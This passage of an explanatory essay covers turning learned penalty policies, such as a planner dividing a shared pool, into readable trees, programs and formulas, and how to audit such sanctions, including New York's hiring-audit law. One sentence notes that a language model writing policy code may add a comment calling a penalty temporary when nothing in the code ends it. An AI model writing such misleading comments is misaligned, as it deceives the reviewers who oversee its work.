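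Two axes can't represent four separate contributions, so the plot treats the three poorer players as a group. It can't show what happens to one of them who gives nothing while the other two give everything. The pool planner would be much harder to plot because it had nine inputs: the size of the pool and each of the four players' last offer and last return. Even if each input could take only ten values, there would be a billion combinations, before counting the planner's memory.

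### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the member do at least 10 hours?" Each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that trains a tree to imitate a network:

1. Let the network make decisions in a simulation, and record each situation and what the network did.
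2. Resample the records so that situations where a bad decision would be costly appear more often.
3. Train a tree on the resampled records.
4. Let the tree make the decisions, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
5. Add these records to the old ones, repeat from step 2, and finally keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is included because a tree makes mistakes, and a mistake can lead to situations the network would never have reached. A tree trained only on the network's own games would have no examples of those situations to follow. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that training only on the network's own games worked less well in the two groups of tasks where they tested it.

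The resampling in step 2 gives each situation *s* the weight

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*V* is the expected total reward if the network carries on as usual, and *Q* is the expected total if it takes action *a* first. The weight is the reward lost by taking the worst possible action. If that action would reduce the total from 1,000 to 990, the weight is 10. If it would reduce the total to 400, the weight is 600, and that situation appears 60 times as often in the training data as the first one.

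Bastani and colleagues also prove that counting how often a copy agrees with the network can favour the worse copy. Their example is like a corridor with the best prize down a side turning near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The network walks left and takes the turning. A copy that always walks left agrees with the network at every step except the turning but wins nothing, while one that always walks right wins nearly as much as the network despite disagreeing with it at almost every step.

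VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final decisions) to get a perfect score in the video game Pong, while an earlier method without the resampling needed 7,967. Smaller trees are sometimes possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER doesn't find the best balance between size and performance. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a way to shorten a finished tree by cutting branches and measuring the reward after each cut, so a designer can see how much each one lowers performance.

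Nobody could keep 769 nodes in mind, but following a single decision through a balanced tree of that size takes only about nine questions. Kohler and colleagues therefore measure how hard it is to follow one decision separately from how hard it is to read the whole policy. A member who has lost their water mainly needs to follow the decision in their own case, while members voting on the rule need to understand all of it.

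Software can check a tree even when it is too big to read. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played 50 perfect games, but a program that searched for starting positions from which it could lose found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree to handle that case, and the program then proved that the corrected tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, but the researchers could not find out whether it made others.

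Planners are harder to turn into decision trees than Pong players because they choose amounts of money rather than just "up", "down" or "stay". When Bastani and colleagues trained a tree to copy a network that also outputs quantities, to control a simulated running robot, the tree earned 96 percent of the network's reward but needed 9,757 nodes.

### Programs and formulas

Programs can express some rules more briefly than trees. The rule "Exclude anyone who returned less than half in two of the last three rounds" takes a line or two of code because a program can store and count past events, while a tree needs each past round as a separate input. To find a *programmatic policy*, researchers choose the operations and inputs a program may use, then search for a program that imitates the network or earns a high reward.

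Limiting programs to a small set of operations keeps them readable but may exclude good programs. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) identifies this as a common weakness of older methods. Bastani and colleagues note that the programs in an early project by Abhinav Verma and others performed worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole on a cart. VIPER did that task perfectly with a three-node decision tree.

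*Symbolic regression* searches for a formula instead. The program starts with many random combinations of variables and operations, measures how well each one reproduces the planner's recorded payouts, and repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones. It usually penalizes longer formulas, so the designer can choose between short, rough formulas and long, accurate ones. Koster and colleagues did a small part of this when they fixed the form of their rule by hand and searched only for the exponent.

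Formulas suit large groups. The pool rule would be just as long for 400 players as for four, whereas a tree with separate tests for each player grows with the group. But smooth formulas are bad at reproducing sharp thresholds. If a network pays nothing to people who give less than half, a smooth approximation may pay something to a person who gives 45 percent and too little to a person who gives 55 percent, even though the second person met the network's threshold.

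### Searching for readable rules directly

Designers can also skip the network and use newer methods in which a language model writes a program, a simulator scores it, and the model revises the best versions based on the results. The 2025 multimodal method also shows the model images of how a program behaved, which can reveal why it failed. A designer of sanctions could similarly show a model which players its last rule excluded and what those players had returned before being excluded.

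*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) tested three such methods on landing a simulated spacecraft and allowed each about 45 requests to a language model. The best method earned an average reward of 66.6 and landed successfully 40 percent of the time, while the other two earned less than 10. The paper attributes the difference to the best method's prompts, which included statistics about each attempt, descriptions of failures and hints about the task.

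The evolved program earned only 67 percent of a trained network's average reward, because the network's results were more consistent, but the program landed successfully more often. A designer has to decide which measure matters before calling either policy better. For an institution, the equivalent choice might be between average earnings and the number of people who end up with nothing.

The language-model search by Niranjani and colleagues produced a rule that later became harmful, but people could read the rule and see that it had no exception. Code can still mislead readers. A model may add a comment calling a penalty temporary when nothing in the program ends it, so reviewers have to check what the code does.

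### Two rules for a network of pools

A 2026 simulation took distillation further than the one-line rule. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, each person has a pool that they share with their neighbours in a social network, and a planner divides every pool. The researchers approximated each of the planner's decisions as a mixture of three simple ones:

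$$\text{share of } j = \omega_E\,\frac{1}{n} + \omega_P\,\frac{c_j}{\sum_k c_k} + \omega_S\,[\,j \text{ is at the centre}\,]$$

*n* is the number of people sharing the pool and *c* is what each person contributed. The bracket equals 1 for the person at the centre and 0 for everyone else, and the three weights add up to 1. The researchers then averaged the weights over similar situations to get two rules.

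The simpler rule uses one of 14 sets of weights, depending on the average wealth of the people sharing the pool. In the poorest pools, it divides about 40 percent equally and 55 percent by contribution. In the next poorest, it divides 95 percent by contribution. The other rule also depends on how many neighbours the person at the centre has, and has 46 sets.

On average, the simpler rule's shares differed from the planner's by 0.7 percentage points per person, but in the poorest pools they differed by 7 points. Those pools had five members each, so the error was about a third of the 20% an equal split would give each member. Errors can also do the most harm in these pools, because people with too little wealth can't contribute at all. The more detailed rule erred most in pools centred on the people with the fewest neighbours.

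The researchers then tested the planner and both rules on new networks for 20,000 rounds, 100 times the length of a training game. The planner did well at first, but on two of the four types of network, cooperation later declined and inequality rose. The more detailed rule kept cooperation high on all four types, while the simpler one worked well only where everyone had the same number of neighbours. A rule made of averages may leave out behaviour that helped the planner only in its training conditions. The simulated people copied better-paid neighbours according to a fixed formula, which real people may not do.

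A mixture of equal and proportional shares described this planner well, but this is less surprising than it looks. Early in training, the planner imitated three hand-written rules, including a version of the pool rule by Koster and colleagues. Training succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts when the examples included that rule and in none of 8 when they didn't. Although the imitation stopped halfway through training, the study is only weak evidence that optimization would arrive at such mixtures by itself.

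The 46 sets of weights are easy to inspect, but it is harder to justify the decisions they produce. For a person with two neighbours, the rule divides 51 percent of the pool by contribution if the members' average wealth is 252 units, and 83 percent if it is 253. The researchers summarize the rule in three principles: protect people on the edge of the network, reward contributions in the middle, and share more equally around the best-connected people. Members could debate those principles, but the sharp change in treatment at 253 units doesn't follow from them.

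### Why rare cases matter most for penalties

The methods differ in what they can reproduce and in where they are likely to go wrong.

| Method | Fidelity | Size | Memory | Rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface plot | Exact for the situations drawn | One picture per setting | None | Invisible unless someone draws them |
| Decision tree | High if the tree is large | From 3 to nearly 10,000 nodes in the examples above | Only if past rounds are inputs | Small trees may omit them, but software can search for failures |
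| Program | Limited by the permitted operations | A few lines or many pages | Can store past events | Can include explicit exceptions |
| Formula | Good for smooth policies | Often one line | Only if past rounds are inputs | May blur thresholds |
| Fitted mixture | Close on average | 14 or 46 sets of weights | Only through accumulated wealth | Largest errors among the poorest or least connected |
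| Direct search | No network to match | Up to the designer | Can store past events | Depends on what the simulation includes |

Errors in rare cases may hardly matter when a network recommends films, but they matter when it imposes penalties, because an effective penalty deters people and so is rare in the records from which a copy learns. Suppose a planner makes 10,000 decisions and excludes somebody in 100 of them. Three very different copies can each match 99 percent of its decisions.

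| Copy | Planner's exclusions reproduced | Extra exclusions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never excludes anyone | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Excludes 100 people, half of them the wrong ones | 50 of 100 | 50 | 99% |
| Excludes everyone the planner does and 100 others | 100 of 100 | 100 | 99% |

The copy that never excludes anyone would be the most misleading description of the planner, because readers would conclude that there was no penalty. The copy with 100 extra exclusions would do the most harm if a group put it in charge. Researchers who distil a sanction should therefore report how many penalties the copy misses and how many it adds, as well as overall agreement.

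VIPER's resampling only partly solves this problem. It gives more weight to serious mistakes, but it judges seriousness by how much a mistake reduces the planner's own reward. If wrongly excluding one person barely changes the group's total earnings, that situation gets a low weight even though the person loses everything. A better weight for sanctions would be the largest loss that a wrong decision could cause any one person.

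### Should the readable rule replace the network?

A readable copy of a learned policy can either explain the network's decisions or replace the network. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) takes the first approach, using a tree as a stand-in for an AI agent to generate explanations of its behaviour. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for replacement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the network in every case would make the network unnecessary, while any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the people affected can't tell when.

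Suppose Brook's members vote for a written rule, but the network continues to decide who gets water. If the two agree 99 percent of the time and there are 480 decisions a year, the network departs from the written rule about five times a year. In some of those cases, a member could lose water under a rule that nobody enacted. This can't happen if Brook applies the written rule instead of the network. How closely the rule matches the network then matters much less than how well it works, which the members can find out only by testing it, as Koster and colleagues did with theirs.

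Rudin also argues that readable models don't usually perform much worse than opaque ones, at least when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula. Anyone who reads the list can see that it rates young men as a risk because of their age and sex, and can object to that, which would be much harder to do with a secret score.

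The evidence from trained policies is more mixed. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved in 2022 that a small tree can always solve a certain type of maze perfectly. Kohler and colleagues object that being a tree doesn't show that a policy is understandable to people, particularly as each question in these trees may combine several measurements. In their own study of about 40,000 copies of trained policies across 16 tasks, simpler policies sometimes performed as well as complicated ones or better, but no type of policy was best on every task. Fairly simple copies could win at Pong, which had 20 inputs, but no copy could solve Seaquest, which had 180.

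That is encouraging for small groups, since the pool planner had only nine inputs. A planner for a city could have thousands, so a readable rule might have to ignore important facts, such as which households have a sick member. The members could add an exception for illness, but they can't do that for every pattern the network has learned.

People can also exploit a rule more easily once they can read it. If everyone knows that half is enough, generous members may give exactly half. This problem is greatest in fraud detection, where publishing every warning sign would help cheats avoid them. For contributions to a shared fund, the group can respond by raising the threshold or paying more for each extra coin. A secret threshold is harder to exploit, but it also catches people like the member of Crane who was one hour short.

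How much performance a group should give up for a readable rule depends on what people stand to lose. In the pool game, players earned only a little less under the readable rule and ended up more equal, so even someone who cared only about results could reasonably choose it. If a network did far better than any readable rule, a group could still use the network for decisions that take little from anyone, such as when to open the water tank, and let only the readable rule cut people off.

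## How to audit a learned sanction

Even if only a readable rule can cut people off, somebody still has to check where the rule came from, what it does in unusual cases, and whether the software applies it as written. It makes sense to check the stages in the order they are built, because a fault in an early stage affects all the later ones.

| Stage | Question | Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
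| Objective | What does the score leave out? | Score two outcomes with the same total but very different losers | Both get the same score |
| Data and virtual players | Do simulated people react to penalties as real people do? | Compare them with people who were penalized | They put up with exclusions that make real people quit |
| Policy | Whom does the network penalize, and when? | Change one input at a time, including to extreme values | Somebody loses everything after a generous return |
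| Readable rule | Does it have harmful cases, and does it match the network? | Check every case, and compare whom each penalizes | The rule leaves out a penalty that the network imposes |
| Decisions after deployment | Does the operator apply the rule that people adopted? | Recalculate past penalties from the recorded facts | Nobody can reproduce a penalty |

The pool planner would fail the first test because its score was the total that players kept. A game in which four players each keep 560 units scores the same as one in which three keep about 747 each and the fourth keeps nothing. An auditor should therefore look for people who are shut out, though the scoring doesn't prove that there will be any.

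At the second stage, an auditor should ask whose behaviour is missing from the data. Koster and colleagues discarded every game in which a player dropped out, about one in ten. That is a common way to clean up an experiment, but players may be especially likely to quit just after being excluded. If so, virtual players trained on the remaining games will seem more patient with exclusion than people are. The researchers also chose among versions of the virtual players partly by their earnings, keeping versions that did well under hand-written rules and badly under a random one. The versions that best predicted individual decisions may have been different. (An auditor should check simple arithmetic too, since the published breakdown of the 537 training games adds up to 573.)

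The policy's average performance can hide large differences between games. In simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, the planner kept the pool going for an average of 271 rounds, plus or minus 251, so many games must have ended much earlier. The researchers also varied the pool's maximum size and growth rate, which had stayed fixed in training, and the planner performed well when either increased. But these tests were simulations, and the virtual players had never encountered such changes either.

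### Six tests for a penalty

A system can perform well on average and still treat a few people terribly. An audit of penalties therefore needs some tests of its own:

1. Does contributing more ever lower a person's payout?
2. Does the penalty change when only an irrelevant fact changes?
3. What is the worst penalty anyone could receive?
4. Can a sanctioned person recover, and how long does it take?
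5. Do penalties fall unequally on different groups?
6. How often do the rule and the network disagree about whom to penalize?

For the first test, the auditor raises one person's contribution, holds everyone else's fixed, and sees whether the payout falls. The second test is similar, but people first have to decide which facts are irrelevant. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this kind of what-if test to individual hiring decisions. Its method flags a decision for human review if the measured bias passes a threshold, but a threshold tuned on one dataset transferred poorly to another. An auditor who borrows a threshold from elsewhere may therefore miss real problems or send reviewers too many false alarms.

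For the third test, the auditor deliberately searches for the worst case, since a random sample will probably miss it. For the fourth, the auditor starts a simulation just after a penalty, has the person do everything they can to comply, and counts the rounds until their payout returns to normal.

To check whether a learned sanction treats groups equally, an auditor should compare their penalty rates directly, and then compare people from each group who did the same thing. Auditors of hiring software usually divide each group's success rate by that of the most successful group. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. This test can miss large differences when penalties are rare. Suppose a rule cuts off water to 1 percent of one group and 3 percent of another. The shares who keep their water are 99 and 97 percent, so the ratio is 0.98 and the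 rule passes, although the second group loses its water three times as often.

For the last test, overall agreement is misleading because penalties are rare. It is better to look only at people whom at least one of the two systems penalizes:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{people penalized by both}}{\text{people penalized by either}}$$

The earlier copy matched 99 percent of a planner's decisions but excluded 50 wrong people. Its *D* is 67 percent, because the planner and the copy excluded 150 people between them, and only 50 of those people were on both lists.

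### Auditing the pool rule

The readable rule from the pool game is a good one to practise on. Its weight on equal shares is *w* = (*R*/200)<sup>22</sup>, where *R* is the size of the pool, and a player who returned nothing gets only the equal part:

$$\frac{wR}{4} = 50\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{23}$$

Because the rule hands out the whole pool, the next one is 1.4 times what the other three return, up to 200.

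| Pool | What the other three returned in total | Next offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 143 or more | 50 |
| 190 | About 136 | 15.4 |
| 180 | About 129 | 4.4 |
| 169 | About 121 | 1.0 |
| 150 | About 107 | 0.07 |

A player can lose nothing or almost everything for the same default. The offer at a pool of 190 is already less than a third of what it is at 200. Some extra severity may be fair when resources are scarce, as with stricter water quotas in a drought, but a pool that is 5% smaller is hardly a shortage. The player also has to choose before knowing what the others will return, so they can't tell which penalty they are risking.

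Below about 169 units, the player receives less than one whole unit and so can't return anything. Recovery then depends on the other three players refilling the pool.

The other players might not have much reason to help an excluded player come back. Suppose one of four players returns nothing in the first round and the others return 40 each. The pool is now 168, and the player who returned nothing gets 0.9 units while the other three get 55.7 each. Those three can return 40 and keep 15.7 each round for the rest of the game. If all four players kept the pool full instead, returning 36 each, they would keep only 14 each. The three therefore earn about 12 percent more by leaving the pool just too low for the excluded player to come back.

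The worst penalty under this rule is therefore exclusion for the rest of the game after a single default. This seems to have been uncommon in the human experiments, since most exclusions were short and players couldn't talk to each other to arrange a longer one. People in a village could easily agree to impose it.

The rule also fails the first test, although it looks harmless when written down. Suppose everyone starts with 50 units and three players return 30 each. If the fourth player returns 46, the next offer they receive is 58.7 units. If they return all 50, it is 56.5. The extra four units help fill the pool, which shifts the rule towards equal shares and so reduces a generous player's share.

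The drop can be much larger later in the game. If one player has been supporting the pool almost alone while the others return 15 units each, raising that player's return from 85 to 97 cuts their next offer from about 110 to 60. This happens only when the pool is nearly full and only to people who return more than about 37 units, but those are the people a group would least want to discourage.

The rule does better at ignoring irrelevant facts. Names and seat numbers don't appear in the formula, so they can't affect an offer. But the rule also ignores how much a player could have returned, which many people would consider relevant. Someone who receives 20 units and returns all 20 gets the same next offer as someone who receives 50 and returns 20.

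The formula isn't enough for the last two tests. To find out whether some groups lose more often, an auditor needs records of who was excluded and why they had returned so little. To measure *D*, the auditor would replay recorded rounds through both the rule and the planner, then compare the exclusions one by one. Because the planner excluded more people after sizable returns, *D* could be high even though the two systems produced similar earnings.

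### Possible reforms

The most obvious reform is a minimum offer, which must be at least three units for a player to recover in a pool of about 150. Players can return only whole units. A player who returns 1 unit is next offered about 1.5, so they can again return only 1. A player who returns 2 is next offered about 2.9, so they can again return at most 2.

| Minimum offer | Rounds of returning every whole unit before the offer passes 36 |
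|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Never |
| 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 |

With a minimum of 10 units, the others lose up to 10 units a round if the person never returns anything. The group could limit this loss by withdrawing the minimum after several refusals, since by then the person has had a real chance to contribute.

Letting people return fractions of a unit would also remove the trap without changing the formula. But recovery would be slow, because a player offered 0.07 units would have to return everything for about 15 rounds to get back to a normal offer.

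A group could instead count the average of each player's last three returns. Someone who returned 36, 36 and then nothing would count as having returned 24. In a pool of 151, they would get about 27 units instead of 0.08. This protects people from a single bad round, but it also lets a player who was generous earlier return little for a round or two and still receive units.

To fix the problem for generous players, the group could give everyone back what they returned and split the growth equally. A player who returned more would then always get a larger next offer, and one who returned nothing would still get 12 units when the others returned 40 each. But when the pool isn't full, this rule is the same as one of the simple mixtures, with a fixed weight of about 0.29 on equal shares. Koster and colleagues tested fixed weights of 0 and 0.5 with people, and both did badly. A reform can pass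 every fairness test and still empty the pool, so members would need to test it with people before adopting it.

### Checking every case or only a sample

A computer can check the readable rule completely. Returns are whole numbers, and the rule needs only each player's last return, because the four returns also determine the size of the pool. The returns can't add up to more than 200, so the number of possible cases is

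$$\binom{204}{4} = 70{,}058{,}751$$

A program that checks 10 million cases a second could check every case in about seven seconds. It could list each one in which returning one more unit lowers an offer, or in which somebody receives too little to return anything. If it found none, the auditor could say that none exists. A small decision tree allows the same certainty with less work. Everyone who reaches the same final branch gets the same treatment, so the auditor only has to check each final branch.

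The planner is much harder to check because its decisions depend on earlier rounds. Two rounds of returns have up to 70 million times 70 million combinations, which would take about 16 years to check at the same speed. Checking every combination in a 40-round game is infeasible. The planner can also hold units back, so the pool's size can no longer be calculated from the returns alone.

An auditor of the planner has to rely on samples. If *n* random cases contain no failure, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below roughly

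$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, it could still fail in as many as 3 cases in 10,000. For a platform that makes a million decisions a year, that is up to 300 wrongful penalties. This estimate holds only if the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* examined how its planner used information about wealth by sampling 2,048 situations and reporting averages. This is a good way to understand the planner's usual behaviour, but the same planner later did badly in longer games on new networks.

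Sampling works better if the auditor concentrates on dangerous cases, such as low pools, people just readmitted, and contributions close to a threshold. A second program can search for the situations that produce the largest penalties. Anything it finds is a real failure, but finding nothing doesn't prove that there are no failures.

The pool planner involves no chance, so the same history always produces the same offers. An auditor with the records and the right version of the network can therefore replay any past decision exactly. If the replay produces different offers, either the records are wrong or somebody has changed the network.

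### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can fit the data and still mislead people about a penalty. The network study described its planner as a mixture of equal shares and shares based on contributions. But in several groups of richer pools, the two kinds of share were so similar that they could barely be told apart in the data.

Suppose five people each contribute 20 units to a shared pool and each receives a fifth of it. These records fit both "we share equally" and "we share in proportion to contribution". If one member then contributes nothing, that person still gets a fifth under the first rule but gets nothing under the second. The earlier records couldn't distinguish the two rules because everyone had contributed the same amount.

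The choice of test conditions can also mislead. The researchers found that the number of neighbours a person had barely affected the planner's decisions on networks where everyone had the same number, but affected them greatly on networks with a few very well-connected people. An auditor who tested only the first kind of network might wrongly assure people that their position didn't affect their treatment.

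Auditors can test an explanation on the people it is meant for. They could give 50 members the explanation and ten past cases and ask them to predict each payout. If the members expect a small reduction where the rule pays nothing, the explanation has failed, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Independence and access

An operator benefits from a favourable audit and can more easily get one if it chooses and pays the auditor. If each auditor has a 30 percent chance of approving a harmful rule, an operator that can approach three auditors and publish only the best result has a 66 percent chance of getting an approval. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call this "opinion shopping" and suggest that licensing or accrediting auditors could help make them independent. A group could also let a regulator or its members choose the auditor, and require the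 operator to register each audit before it begins so that it can't hide an unfavourable result.

An independent auditor still needs enough access to the system. With *black-box access*, an auditor can only submit cases and see the results, which is enough to check whether a larger contribution lowers a payout, but not to find out what the planner's score left out or whose data trained the virtual players. Gerchick and colleagues favour broader access where feasible, and describe a proposal that would let auditors run any test remotely without seeing the network's parameters. This would protect much of what a company wants to keep secret. For a learned sanction, the auditor should also get the training objective, the data and the virtual players.

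The auditor also has to know that the tested system is the one in use, because an operator could submit a mild version and run a harsher one. A digital fingerprint of the network's file, recorded during the audit and later compared at random times with the file in use, would make this swap much harder to hide.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to get an independent audit of those tools every year. The audit compares results by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

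Few employers seem to do this. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule people. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The operator of an automated penalty could likewise say that a manager makes the final decision. A duty to audit sanctions should depend on what people can lose rather than on how much weight the operator says it gives the software.

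The published audits have serious weaknesses too. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them and collected 116, in 44 reports. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. About 16 percent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in some cases the auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those audits did not measure how the tool treats anybody. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when information about sex or race was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

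Missing information can change the result completely. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and there are 50 more applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere between

$$\frac{40}{150} = 27\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{40 + 50}{150} = 60\%$$

The ratio could then be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This extreme case assumes that the missing people all belong to one group, which is unlikely. Under the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent. Auditors of sanctions will have the same problem if people leave after a penalty without answering questions about themselves.

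New York City did little to catch bad audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The state's auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the responsible department. A harmful tool can look safe when so few complaints get through.

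The law also left much of the method open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors must decide for themselves how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers also have a reason to keep the results quiet, because a published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination. DLA Piper advises companies to consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings confidential.

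Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new data-analysis division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. But the city's oversight of its own software has similar gaps. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes another state audit, which found that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used.

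The EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms since 2024. But *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors' reports on algorithms don't always have to be disclosed, which makes it harder for others to learn what a good audit involves.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that a public agency keep every audit in one place, that old reports stay available, and that employers register an audit before they use a tool. All three would suit learned sanctions. The New York law also has another gap, which is that it requires an audit but no action when the results are bad. Brook's members could avoid this by agreeing beforehand which results would suspend a penalty. For example, if an audit found that a neighbour could lose water by doing more work, the software would stop cutting anyone off until the members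 had voted on a repair.
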